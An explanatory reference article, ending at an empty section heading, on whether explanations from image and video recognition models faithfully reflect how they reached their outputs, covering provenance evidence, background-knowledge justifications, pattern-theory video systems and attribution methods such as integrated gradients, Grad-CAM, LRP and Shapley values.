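# Do explanations built from input evidence and background knowledge show how a recognition model reached its output?

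## What are the two parts of such an explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A recognition model is a computer system that assigns a label or description to an input, such as a photograph, video or sound recording. Many of these systems show an explanation next to the label. Suppose one receives a photograph of a small bird on a branch and outputs "kingfisher". A coloured overlay marks the bird's blue back and long bill, and text under the picture reads, "Kingfishers have blue backs and long bills."

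This explanation contains two separate claims about the model, though most people would read it as one. The overlay implies that the blue back and the bill led to the output, so the model might have given another label to a bird with a brown back or a stubby bill. The line of text implies that the model used a general fact about kingfishers to get from those features to the name. Either claim can be true without the other, and both can be false even though the bird is a kingfisher.

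A feature is any property of the input to which a model can respond, from the brightness of one pixel to the shape of a bill. The overlay is provenance evidence, the part of an explanation that traces a conclusion to particular features or regions of the input. The line of text is a semantic justification, which supports the conclusion with general facts that no one can observe in the photograph alone. ("Semantic justification" is this reference's own label, not a standard term.) These facts are part of background knowledge, which consists of facts, rules or associations that hold beyond the one input. A system may store this knowledge as sentences or rules in a knowledge base, or only as associations in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

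Here, "provenance" means only the link back to the input. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, use the word more broadly. They want an explanation to record which domain knowledge a system relied on and how its builders obtained it. They would count the field guide behind the line about kingfishers as provenance.

Current models produce explanations of this kind on request. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, classify pictures using labelled examples. One prompt has the model list the features visible in the picture, then write a small knowledge base of IF-THEN rules drawn from the examples, and then pick the rule that the picture satisfies best, using only the listed features as evidence. Another has it do much the same in description logic, a formal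 language in which a program can check whether a conclusion follows. Such a check could establish that a label such as "kingfisher" follows from the listed features and the stated rules, but not that the model used them to reach it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their paper is about language processing, but *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) starts from the same definitions for models that handle images.

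A post-hoc explanation, one that a separate step produces after the output, is the kind most likely to be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an added text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Training makes its text resemble what a person would write, but doesn't tie that text to the computation inside the model. The resulting explanations tend to be plausible and may also be faithful, but their faithfulness isn't guaranteed. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models that their designers call "inherently interpretable", which they consider a claim that has to be verified.

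Jacovi and Goldberg think an expert cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Someone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation, and anyone else would have nothing to compare it with. The expert would be rating plausibility instead. They similarly exclude human-written "correct" answers from tests of faithfulness, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

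*CAuSE* (2025) presents a method for generating text explanations of classifiers that combine images and text, and one of its examples shows why this exclusion matters. A person would point to the black clouds in the picture, but the generated explanation suggested that the classifier may have relied on the picture being black and white. That explanation scores lower on similarity to human-written ones, but it is more useful for finding out what is wrong with the classifier.

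Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will misdescribe what the model did for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. For example, the kingfisher overlay might be reliable for birds against open sky but poor for birds over water.

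A short explanation can still be faithful. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences and reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, and they want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Two features out of thousands can therefore be enough if they mattered for the comparison being made. For example, a blue back does little to distinguish a kingfisher from a blue jay, so that distinction depends mostly on the bill.

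No one can observe the decision process of a large network directly, so researchers use proxies to assess faithfulness, and these rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that results from these proxies can vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

Whether an explanation is faithful is separate from whether its background knowledge is true. The line about kingfishers is true of the familiar European species, even if the model never used it. Conversely, a model might apply the rule that every blue bird with a long bill is a kingfisher. That rule is false, but an explanation that quotes it would be faithful.

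An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method for marking the image patches that count towards a label. In a well-known example from the paper, a Google neural network looked at a picture with an acoustic guitar in it and gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" only 0.24. The patches that LIME marked for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which may well have been the real reason for the wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method of explanation should work for a model's mistakes just as it does for its successes.

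### Introspection and justification

Researchers distinguished between describing how a system reached a conclusion and arguing for that conclusion long before neural networks became the main method of image recognition. Expert systems such as MYCIN, an early medical diagnosis program, reached their conclusions by applying rules. According to Chari and colleagues, a "how" explanation from such a system contained a trace of its operation, and a "why" explanation justified its conclusion. The two were often similar because the rules that supported the conclusion were also the rules the program had run.

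In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspective explanations from justifications, crediting the distinction to a 2014 workshop paper by Biran and McKeown and to *Generating Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016). An introspective explanation reflects a neural network's own process, for example that it output "skiing" because it focused on a particular region of the picture. A justification gives evidence for the answer whether or not the network used it, for example that the person is on a snowy hill and has skis on. Park and colleagues point out that the two attention maps their own model produces, one for the answer and one for the text, need not agree.

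Hendricks and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bird, the Western Grebe. An introspective account would cite the high activation of "filter 2" in the network, while a justification would cite the bird's red eyes. They chose to build justifications because these may be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. Their system writes its sentence from the image and the label the model has already predicted. They say that where the image alone might lead the text generator to write "red eyebrow", information about the species can make "red eye" more likely. This makes the sentence more accurate about the bird, but a phrase that looks like an observation may come partly from the label.

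They also distinguish an explanation from a definition, which depends only on the label and so is the same for every picture of the species. The line under the kingfisher is a definition in this sense.

Either the overlay or the line of text can be introspection or justification. An overlay is introspective if a program computes it from the quantities that produced the label, but it is only a justification if a second program finds the parts of a bird and colours them in. The line of text is introspective if the model retrieved the fact it states while computing its answer.

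Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, offer a more formal account. For them an explanation consists of evidence and an interpretation of that evidence. By evidence they mean objective information that stems from the model, such as gradients, attention weights or parameters, and not the bird's back or bill. A computational method ξ extracts the evidence e from the input x, the output ŷ and the model M, or from some of these. An interpretation g then gives the evidence a meaning, and the result is the explanation E:

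e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

With the overlay, e is a grid of numbers, and g is the reading "a high number means that this patch mattered for the label". The reading can be false even if the numbers are real. Rizzo and colleagues give the example of attention weights. Researchers commonly took each weight to be the importance of one piece of the input. This reading was plausible, but Rizzo and colleagues judge that later studies disproved it.

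They also sketch how one might score the faithfulness of a whole explanation, Φ. For each step i of the model's computation that involves the evidence, φᵢ is the accuracy with which the interpretation describes that step, and εᵢ is the extent to which the evidence figures in it:

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

An accurate interpretation of numbers that involve only a small part of the network therefore gets a low score. Other formulas are possible, and no one can look up φᵢ. In discussing attention, Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that the faithful interpretation is unknown and that researchers have to guess at one, which further work may refute.

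The claim that the model used the fact given in the line of text is also an interpretation. It needs evidence beyond the text itself, such as a log entry made when the program retrieved the fact.

### Four routes to "kingfisher"

Imagine four models receive the same photograph, with the photographer's small watermark in one corner. Each outputs "kingfisher" with the same overlay and the same line of text.

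In one model, both parts of the explanation are faithful. A detector finds the blue back and the long bill, and a program then searches a store of facts about birds and outputs the name of the bird whose entry matches. The overlay and the text reproduce these steps, much as an expert system could print the rules it had run.

Another model predicts the label directly from the blue back and the bill, through its trained weights, and a second program then adds a line from a field guide. The overlay is faithful, but the cited fact played no part in the prediction. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, describe a working system of this type for share prices instead of birds. A classifier with 23 features predicts whether a stock will rise or fall over the next ten business days. The system explains the role of important features, based partly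 on each feature's actual effect, which is its value multiplied by its learned weight. It can also add general sentences about a feature, which it extracted from Wikipedia ahead of time, once for each model. The classifier doesn't use these sentences, so deleting them all would leave every prediction unchanged.

The weights of the bird model may also contain the fact about kingfishers in another form, and the sentence from the field guide would then be closer to faithful than it looks. But the weights may instead encode something narrower, such as a certain turquoise next to a dark diagonal edge, which happens to pick out the kingfishers in the training pictures. The sentence does not help us tell which of these the weights encode.

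Now suppose that the user types a question along with the photograph, "Which bird has this blue back and long bill?" Background knowledge connects a blue back and a long bill with kingfishers, so a model could output "kingfisher" from the wording alone, even if the picture were a grey square. In this case, the output depends on the question and the general fact, not on the marked regions.

Neither part of the explanation is faithful for the remaining model, because the watermark determined the label. Most of the kingfisher pictures in its training data came from one photographer, and the model learned to respond to her website's name.

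According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), roughly one fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, a collection used for image recognition competitions, have a watermark in the lower left corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that the organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for many years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that a classifier no longer recognised a horse image as one after researchers removed the watermark, and that it labelled a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they added it. The same work found that a deep neural network responded to the objects themselves, so two models could give the same photograph the same correct label for different reasons.

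In that study, a map of the classifier's own internal quantities revealed the watermark. An overlay from a separate program for finding the parts of a horse would have marked the mane and legs, and no one would have noticed that the classifier was using the watermark.

This is also how four such different models can come with the same explanation. Suppose the program that generates the explanation receives only the picture and the label. In the notation of Rizzo and colleagues, ξ and g then do not use M, while x and ŷ are the same for all four models. Unless the program involves randomness, it will print the same explanation for each model. That explanation happens to be right for the model that did look up the fact. More detail or better prose would not help a reader tell the models apart, because the missing information is about M.

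### Changing what the explanation names

The four models' outputs respond differently to interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, the knowledge or an internal state of the model, made to see whether the output changes. In the simplest version of the example, three interventions are enough to tell the models apart.

| What produced "kingfisher" | Paint out the blue back and the bill | Replace the fact about kingfishers | Remove the watermark |
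|---|---|---|---|
| The marked features, matched to the stored fact | Label changes | Label changes | Label stays |
| The marked features alone | Label changes | Label stays | Label stays |
| The fact and the wording of the question | Label stays | Label changes | Label stays |
| The watermark | Label stays | Label stays | Label changes |

For input features, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithfulness test called erasure. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the parts of the input it ranks as most relevant should change the model's decision, and deleting the parts it ranks as least relevant should not.

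Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated a test of this kind for models that answer questions about images. Their program gets an answer and an explanation from the model, identifies the visual concepts the explanation names, alters those concepts in the picture with an image generator, and scores how the answer and explanation change. On 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, they found substantial gaps in faithfulness.

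Those edits concern what is visible in the picture. Testing the general fact requires changing it, for instance by replacing the stored entry with "Kingfishers have brown backs and short bills" and running the same photograph again. This is simple with a knowledge base but much harder when the association exists only in a network's weights.

Either result can mislead. If the orange breast is enough by itself for the model to output "kingfisher", the label will stay the same when the blue back is removed, even if the blue contributed. The only sign of that contribution may be a drop in the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the label does change, the reason may be that a bird with a grey smear for a back resembles nothing in the training pictures, rather than that the model relied on the blue.

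## Is the explanation exact when the system reasons with the structure it shows?

In the kingfisher example, the only model with a fully faithful explanation matched detected features to a stored fact and printed the steps. Aakur, de Souza and Sarkar (2017), in *Going Deeper with Semantics*, describe a real system that works similarly. It names activities in short videos, such as "pour oil" or "tidy cabinet", and displays a diagram of the objects, actions and general facts that support the name. The system builds many candidate diagrams, scores each one, and takes the label from the highest-scoring one, so no separate program draws the diagram afterwards.

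### How the system builds an interpretation

Aakur and colleagues call each diagram an interpretation, a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the links are "bonds". The approach comes from pattern theory, Ulf Grenander's mathematical language for describing complex patterns as combinations of simple parts.

Some nodes stand for features computed from the video, such as HOG, a histogram of the directions of edges in the picture. Grounded concepts are actions and objects with direct evidence in the video, such as an egg that a classifier has detected. Ungrounded concepts are background knowledge about the grounded ones, for instance that an egg is food, and need no visual evidence of their own.

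A support bond connects a grounded concept to a feature, and its strength comes from the classifier's confidence. Aakur and colleagues write that these bonds preserve the concepts' provenance, so they are the system's provenance evidence.

Semantic bonds connect concepts to each other and supply the semantic justification. They come from ConceptNet, a public database of assertions such as "Egg IsA food", which covers more than three million everyday concepts and over 25 types of relation. Each assertion has a weight that reflects how well ConceptNet's sources support it, and a negative weight means the two concepts don't go together.

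Often ConceptNet has no direct link between two things that a classifier has found. In the example that Aakur and colleagues give, nothing connects "egg" with "put", but both have a link to "plate", and people do put eggs on plates. "Plate" is then what they call a contextualization cue. Formally, a concept gₖ is a cue for gᵢ and gⱼ if

not (gᵢ R gⱼ), and gᵢ R gₖ, and gₖ R gⱼ

where R means that ConceptNet contains a relation between the two. For a video of someone tidying a cabinet, the system connected "tidy" and "cabinet" through "storage" and "organization".

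### The score

Each bond has an energy. For a support bond it depends on f, which comes from the classifier's confidence, and for a semantic bond on φ, the strength of the assertion in ConceptNet (not the accuracy that Rizzo and colleagues write with the same letter):

a_sup = tanh(f)

a_sem = tanh(φ)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. A strength of 2 already gives 0.96 and a strength of 3 gives 0.995, so no single bond can swamp the others. The total energy of an interpretation c is minus the sum of its bond energies, plus a cost Q:

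E(c) = −Σ (a_sup + a_sem) + Q(c)

Q counts the open bonds of the ungrounded concepts, meaning the outgoing bonds that lead nowhere, and multiplies the count by a constant k. This discourages the system from filling the graph with facts that connect to nothing. Low energy means high probability:

P(c) ∝ exp(−E(c))

In this example with invented numbers, someone drops a teabag into a cup, and the classifiers give "stir" a score of 0.8, "add" 0.6 and "teabag" 0.7. ConceptNet links "stir" to "teabag" with a strength of 0.1 and "add" to "teabag" with a strength of 0.5. The example leaves out ungrounded concepts to keep the sums short, so Q is zero.

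| Interpretation | Support for the verb | Support for "teabag" | Semantic bond | Energy | Energy without the semantic bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir, teabag | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.100 | −1.37 | −1.27 |
| Add, teabag | 0.537 | 0.604 | 0.462 | −1.60 | −1.14 |

"Add, teabag" has the lower energy and wins. Without the semantic bonds the order reverses, because the classifier was more confident about "stir". So in this example the background knowledge determined the label. The strength of 0.5 needn't be accurate, since any value above about 0.23 would give the same label.

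Aakur and colleagues report a real case of this kind. The classifiers gave "stir" and "teabag" higher confidence than the correct pair, "add" and "teabag", but the system still reached the correct interpretation. They credit the contextualization cues for this. They also report that for many videos, the label with the highest confidence was not the one in the best interpretation.

A cue enters the sum in the same way as a direct link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "plate" has a bond of strength 0.4 with "egg" and 0.5 with "put". The two bonds together lower the energy by 0.84. If "plate" also has one open bond and k is 0.1, the penalty raises the energy by 0.10.

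With millions of concepts, the system cannot score every possible graph, so it searches by sampling. The classifiers propose up to five labels for each action or object, and the program adds cues to them from ConceptNet. It then changes the graph by simulated annealing, a partly random method that accepts some changes for the worse so that the search does not get stuck early. Some changes alter the graph's layout. In others, the program removes a randomly chosen concept and its cues, tries several substitutes, and inserts the one that gives the lowest energy, along with its cues. At the end, it keeps the ten best interpretations it has found.

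### Does the background knowledge change the labels?

Aakur and colleagues deliberately used weak visual features when they tested the system on Breakfast Actions, a collection of more than 1,000 cooking videos. The full system's precision was 42.98%, compared with 33.40% for a version without contextualization and 38.60% for an earlier pattern-theory system that learned its semantic relations from annotated videos.

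The version that scored 33.40% still used ConceptNet. It used the weights of direct links between pairs of concepts and set the bond to zero where there was no link. The comparison therefore measures the value of the cues, not the value of background knowledge as a whole.

Aakur and colleagues divided the activities into four groups by number of training examples, and the full system scored between 34.8% and 40.1% in each. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the overall score of 42.98% must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The paper also gives 42.98% as the system's score for captioning another collection of videos, which may be a coincidence. The direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size, because the version with cues was ahead in all four groups, by 9.4 points for activities with at most ten training examples and by between 1.1 and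 4.1 points in the others.

So the cues improve the labels on average, unlike a sentence from a field guide added after the prediction. This doesn't show that they improved the label of any particular video. If precision is roughly the share of videos labelled correctly, a gain of ten points could mean that the cues corrected ten labels in a hundred and introduced no errors, or corrected thirty and introduced twenty errors. In many other videos, the two versions presumably gave the same label. The facts in the diagram still lowered the energy of the winning interpretation there, but it would have won without them.

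A user could settle this for a single video by removing the semantic bonds and running the search again. Recalculating the energies of the interpretations already found, as in the teabag table, is quicker but less thorough, because a new search might find a different best interpretation.

The same check would help when the label is odd. For a video annotated "Add salt and pepper", the system produced "Spoon salt and pepper". Aakur and colleagues regard this as a reasonable paraphrase that ConceptNet's wider vocabulary made possible. Whether ConceptNet or the weak visual features led the system to choose "spoon" depends on the support and semantic energies of the two interpretations.

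### Is it "inherently explainable"?

Aakur, de Souza and Sarkar (2018), in *On the Inherent Explainability of Pattern Theory-Based Video Event Interpretations*, make the stronger claim that these diagrams are "inherently explainable". They propose six questions for probing how well the model can justify a decision, and demonstrate the idea with a dialogue program that draws its answers from the interpretations. The questions are meant to help people understand how the model infers an interpretation and find its weaknesses. Aakur's dissertation, *Beyond Labels and Captions* (2019), repeats the claim and presents separating recognition from reasoning as a way towards visual understanding that isn't limited to one domain.

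Jacovi and Goldberg would want to verify such a claim, and much of it is correct. The bonds in the diagram are the terms of the score that selected the label. Someone who has the energies can work out how much each bond contributed and whether the winner would still beat a given rival without it. A heat map or a generated sentence doesn't allow this, because neither usually lists the terms in the model's own sum. The explanation is therefore exact for the choice between two scored interpretations.

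The explanation is exact only for the reasoning that follows the classifiers' labels. For Breakfast Actions, the classifiers were linear support vector machines, which separate categories by a weighted sum of features. Their weights can be inspected, but they apply to counts of edge directions and movements, and few people could recognise a teabag in them. For the captioning experiments, the features came from a deep neural network and were averaged over all the frames, so a support bond could not show when an object appeared. In both cases, the bond records the classifier's confidence without the reason for it. If the classifier had learned to respond to a mug that happened to be in most of the teabag videos, the diagram would be the same, as with the watermark in the kingfisher example.

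The diagram also doesn't show how the system found the winning interpretation. That interpretation had the lowest energy of those simulated annealing visited, but others may have lower energy. Another run could visit a different set. A correct label may have lost because its score was worse or because the search never reached it, and someone who sees only the winning diagram can't tell which.

Energies also mean little on their own. That "add, teabag" has an energy of −1.60 explains nothing until one learns that "stir, teabag" had −1.37. The comparison that people usually want, according to Miller's survey, is here with an interpretation that the diagram leaves out. The system could easily display it, since it keeps its ten best. Aakur and Sarkar (2019), in *Abductive Reasoning as Self-Supervision for Common Sense Question Answering*, use much the same energies to answer multiple-choice questions,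 and they define a win by comparing pairs. The probability that interpretation i beats interpretation j is

P(i > j) = P(i) / (P(i) + P(j))

With the invented teabag numbers, this comes to about 0.56 in favour of "add". A user who saw 0.56 would know the decision was close, which isn't clear from a diagram with one winner.

Some facts in a diagram may not affect the choice a user cares about. One interpretation in the 2017 paper reads "pour oil (liquid) (fuel) (black)". The cue "liquid" could well help, because people pour liquids. It is harder to see why "fuel" or "black" would favour pouring over, say, stirring. Suppose "black" has a bond only with "oil", with an invented strength of 0.3. It then lowers the energy of both "pour oil" and "stir oil" by 0.29, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

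However, the same bond could matter in a comparison with "pour milk", since milk would not get the 0.29. This is a little worrying, because "black" is an ungrounded concept and no classifier has checked the colour of the oil. The system would rank oil above milk because of ConceptNet's general assertions about oil, even if the liquid in the video were pale yellow. More generally, the formula favours objects about which ConceptNet has many strong assertions, unless the penalty for open bonds or the fixed number of bonds for each concept cancels the advantage. A person who read "black" in the diagram could easily mistake it for something the system had detected. Aakur and colleagues use colour to separate grounded from ungrounded nodes in their figures, so it is important to keep this distinction when a program turns the diagram into a sentence.

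### A probabilistic layer over a neural network

*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach with a different kind of structure. GoogLeNet, a neural network for images, assigns labels to each frame of a video. A second layer then corrects these labels and answers questions such as "Does the person cut a carrot?" It relies on relationships between labels, learned from annotated videos, rather than on general assertions like those in ConceptNet.

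The second layer is a cutset network, which is a decision tree with probabilities. At each node the tree splits on whether one label is true, for instance whether a carrot is present. Each branch has a probability, and each leaf holds a small model of how the remaining labels depend on each other. The probability of a complete set of labels is the product of the branch probabilities on the way down and the probability that the leaf assigns to the rest. In the version that Roy and colleagues use, the branch probabilities depend on GoogLeNet's output x, and the true labels y in frame t also depend on those in the frame before:

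P(y¹, …, yⁿ | x¹, …, xⁿ) = P(y¹ | x¹) × Π P(yᵗ | xᵗ, yᵗ⁻¹), with the product running from t = 2 to n

The dependence on the previous frame is useful because people do not usually put down a carrot and pick up an orange within a fraction of a second.

Roy and colleagues criticise methods that explain a neural network with a separate model, because nothing guarantees that the two agree. They describe their own explanations as faithful to the model, and they are right in one important respect, because the answer and the explanation come from the same probability distribution. But for a whole video, the calculation is only approximate. A cutset network can quickly compute exact probabilities for a single frame, but exact inference over many linked frames is intractable in general. The system therefore estimates the probabilities from random samples of possible label sequences, using 100 samples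 in the experiments.

Unlike the pattern-theory diagram, the display ranks rival activities, so a user might see "cut, carrot, cutting-board" in first place, followed by "cut, carrot, plate" and "cut, orange, plate". Roy and colleagues suggest that someone who often sees "orange" as the runner-up to "carrot" may guess that the system confuses them because of their colour. That guess is about GoogLeNet, though, and the probabilistic layer can't confirm it. They describe GoogLeNet's output as that of a noisy sensor, and their cutset network models the sensor's errors but not which pixels caused them.

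The correcting layer changes the output. On videos of laboratory work, the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between predicted and true labels, rose from 0.63 for GoogLeNet alone to 0.83 for the full system. On cooking videos, it rose only from 0.861 to 0.867. The test sets contained only one laboratory video and three cooking videos.

These corrections make the display harder to interpret. GoogLeNet may label a frame "orange", and the layer above may change this to "carrot" because the previous frame showed a carrot or because the network has learned to correct this common GoogLeNet error. The interface then lists "carrot" among the components detected in the video, with a probability beside it. A user would reasonably assume that the system had recognised a carrot in that frame, when the label came largely from context. The pattern-theory diagram is clearer because it shows support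 bonds separately from semantic ones.

Roy and colleagues also had 80 people answer questions about cooking videos while seeing the system's answers. The half who also saw explanations made fewer errors (9.7%) than the others (13.1%). The researchers had arranged for 80% of the system's answers to be correct. When the system was wrong, people accepted its answer about as often with explanations as without, and the difference was not significant. The study measured how useful the explanations were for this task, not whether they were faithful.

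### What Aakur's group has built since

The group's later systems rely more on neural networks, and their explanations are less closely tied to their decisions. Aakur and Sarkar used their energy-based program's answers as labels to train separate neural networks, which reached up to 75% of the performance of networks trained on human annotations. The graph still explains why the program chose each label, but not how the trained network answers a new question.

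Aakur, Kundu and Gunti returned to video in *Knowledge Guided Learning* (2022) with a system called KGL. It recognises activities in egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera that a person wears, without a list of possible activities. An object detector finds the kinds of object it was trained on, and KGL uses ConceptNet to translate these into the objects of the new setting. When the detector misses the important object, KGL may instead use whatever is closest to where the wearer is looking.

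*Discovering Novel Actions from Open World Egocentric Videos* (Kundu, Trehan and Aakur, 2023) presents ALGO as an improvement on KGL. ALGO replaces KGL's detector with CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. Its energy has three terms: one for the object, one for how well the verb and the object go together according to ConceptNet, and one for the verb in the video. The two systems were compared on GTEA Gaze, a set of videos of people preparing meals, with 380 possible combinations of verb and object. ALGO identified activities with 15.05% accuracy, compared with 4.91% for KGL.

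In some ways ALGO's explanations are easier to check than those of the 2017 system. CLIP receives only a 200-by-200-pixel square around the point of gaze, or around the centre of the picture if there is no gaze data, so nothing outside that square can have affected the object's score in that frame. When it connects verbs with objects, ALGO also discards paths through ConceptNet that lack relations such as UsedFor, HasProperty or IsA, because a generic link like RelatedTo doesn't show what people do with an object. This should remove some irrelevant facts, but it might keep "black" if ConceptNet lists black as a property of oil.

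But ALGO no longer keeps visual evidence and background knowledge apart. To score an object, it looks up related concepts in ConceptNet, has CLIP score those against the image too, and combines the scores using ConceptNet's weights. The score for "knife" could therefore rise because CLIP also found a good match for "utensil". The verb term mixes the two further. At first ALGO treats all verbs as equally likely in the video and chooses among them using the objects and ConceptNet. It then uses its own top five verbs for each clip as targets to train a mapping from video features to words, and feeds the mapping's output back into the energy as visual evidence for the verb. After a round or two, some of the apparent visual evidence is ConceptNet's earlier influence, stored in the mapping's weights.

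*ProbRes* (Kundu, Vellamchetti and Aakur, 2025), the most recent of these systems, uses ConceptNet differently, to guide a search. Without such guidance, a vision-language model, which compares video with text, would have to score every possible activity to find the best. In EPIC-Kitchens, a large collection of kitchen videos, that means 29,100 combinations of verb and object. ProbRes uses ConceptNet to estimate which combinations are plausible and samples from those first. Later it samples in proportion to this plausibility multiplied by the vision-language model's score. It needs 3,000 calls to the model instead of 29,100 and gets slightly better results.

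ProbRes is much more accurate than the earlier systems. On GTEA Gaze, ProbRes with the vision-language model LaViLa scored 33.8 for activities, compared with 29.0 for LaViLa alone, 15.1 for ALGO and 6.6 for KGL. Kundu and colleagues attribute the weak results of ALGO and KGL to their fixed knowledge graphs, which can't adapt to open-ended settings.

According to the algorithm in the paper, ProbRes ranks the final candidates only by the sum of the vision-language model's scores for how well the video matches the whole phrase, the verb and the object. That sum does not include ConceptNet, although another formula in the paper includes its influence at this step. Yet removing ConceptNet from the system markedly lowered performance. If the ranking works as the algorithm describes, ConceptNet helps by influencing which candidates the vision-language model scores. Suppose ProbRes outputs "take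 fork" and cites ConceptNet's link between the two words. Deleting that link after the search would not change the ranking, but deleting it before the search might keep "take fork" from becoming a candidate.

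## Does the highlighted evidence match what the model used?

The systems from Aakur's group use a classifier or a vision-language model to score the visual evidence, but it gives no reason for the score. Attribution methods are meant to supply the reason by giving each input feature a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. If the features are pixels or patches, a program can display the numbers as colours over the picture. This makes a heat map, or saliency map, and the overlay on the kingfisher could be one.

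Whether a heat map is faithful depends partly on what "contributed" means, and the main methods define it differently.

### Five ways to compute a contribution

Let F(x) be the score that a model gives "kingfisher" for the picture x, and let xⱼ be the value of one pixel. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

Gⱼ = ∂F(x)/∂xⱼ

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly, so contribution here means sensitivity. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero. For example, if a bird is so blue that the score has levelled off, making it slightly less blue won't change the score.

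Integrated gradients avoids this problem, known as saturation, by comparing the picture with a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of any features. The baseline is often a black picture. The method fades the baseline gradually into the picture and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x̄), so a pixel's contribution means its share of the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. These shares depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel always gets zero because xⱼ − x̄ⱼ is zero, even if the model relied on the bird's black bill.

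Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer contains a stack of coarse grids, Aᵏ, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the grid's Z locations, and then adds the weighted grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏ(location)

M(location) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(location))

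A location contributes if it contains patterns that generally raise the score. Many networks end in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The program stretches this grid over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. At each neuron j it divides the neuron's relevance Rⱼ among the neurons i that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

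Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. A pixel's contribution is the share of the score that arrives back at it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the members of a team. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are present. The value of feature i is

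φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that does not contain i

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change that adding i makes to the model's output, over all possible orders of adding the features. Each extra feature doubles the number of feature sets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of those sets. For pictures, they usually treat groups of pixels as the features.

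### When either feature would have been enough

The definitions give different results when the evidence is redundant. For example, a detector might output 1 if a photograph shows a blue back or an orange breast, and 0 otherwise. If a photograph shows both, covering either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still visible, so each feature scores 0 by single removal.

The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over the two orders in which the back and breast can be added. The back raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is the breast's.

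Both numbers are correct. The 0 is how much the output would change if the bird lost this feature, and the 1/2 is the share of the credit the feature should get. Covering the back would therefore not lower the output, even though the feature gets half the credit, but this does not prove that the detector ignores blue backs.

A second detector that requires both features makes the difference clearer. To calculate gradients, let a and b measure how visible the back and the breast are, from 0 to 1. The first detector is then described by a + b − ab, and the second by ab.

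| Score of each feature when both are fully visible | Either feature is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removing that feature alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline with neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for both detectors, although only the first still works when one feature is missing. Gradients and single removal distinguish the two detectors, but they give the first detector's features a score of 0, the same as a feature it never responds to. Covering the back and the breast together would show that the first detector needs at least one of them.

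Redundancy also affects training, because nearly every kingfisher has both features. Two training runs could produce equally accurate models, one that relies on the back and one that relies on the breast. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. If a ranking puts the back first for both models, it is unfaithful to one of them. If it changes with the model, it isn't stable, and if it ranks the features equally, it isn't complete. A ranking can still be faithful to one particular model, so people who need an explanation of that model can still get one, but without assurance that a retrained model would work the same way.

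### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

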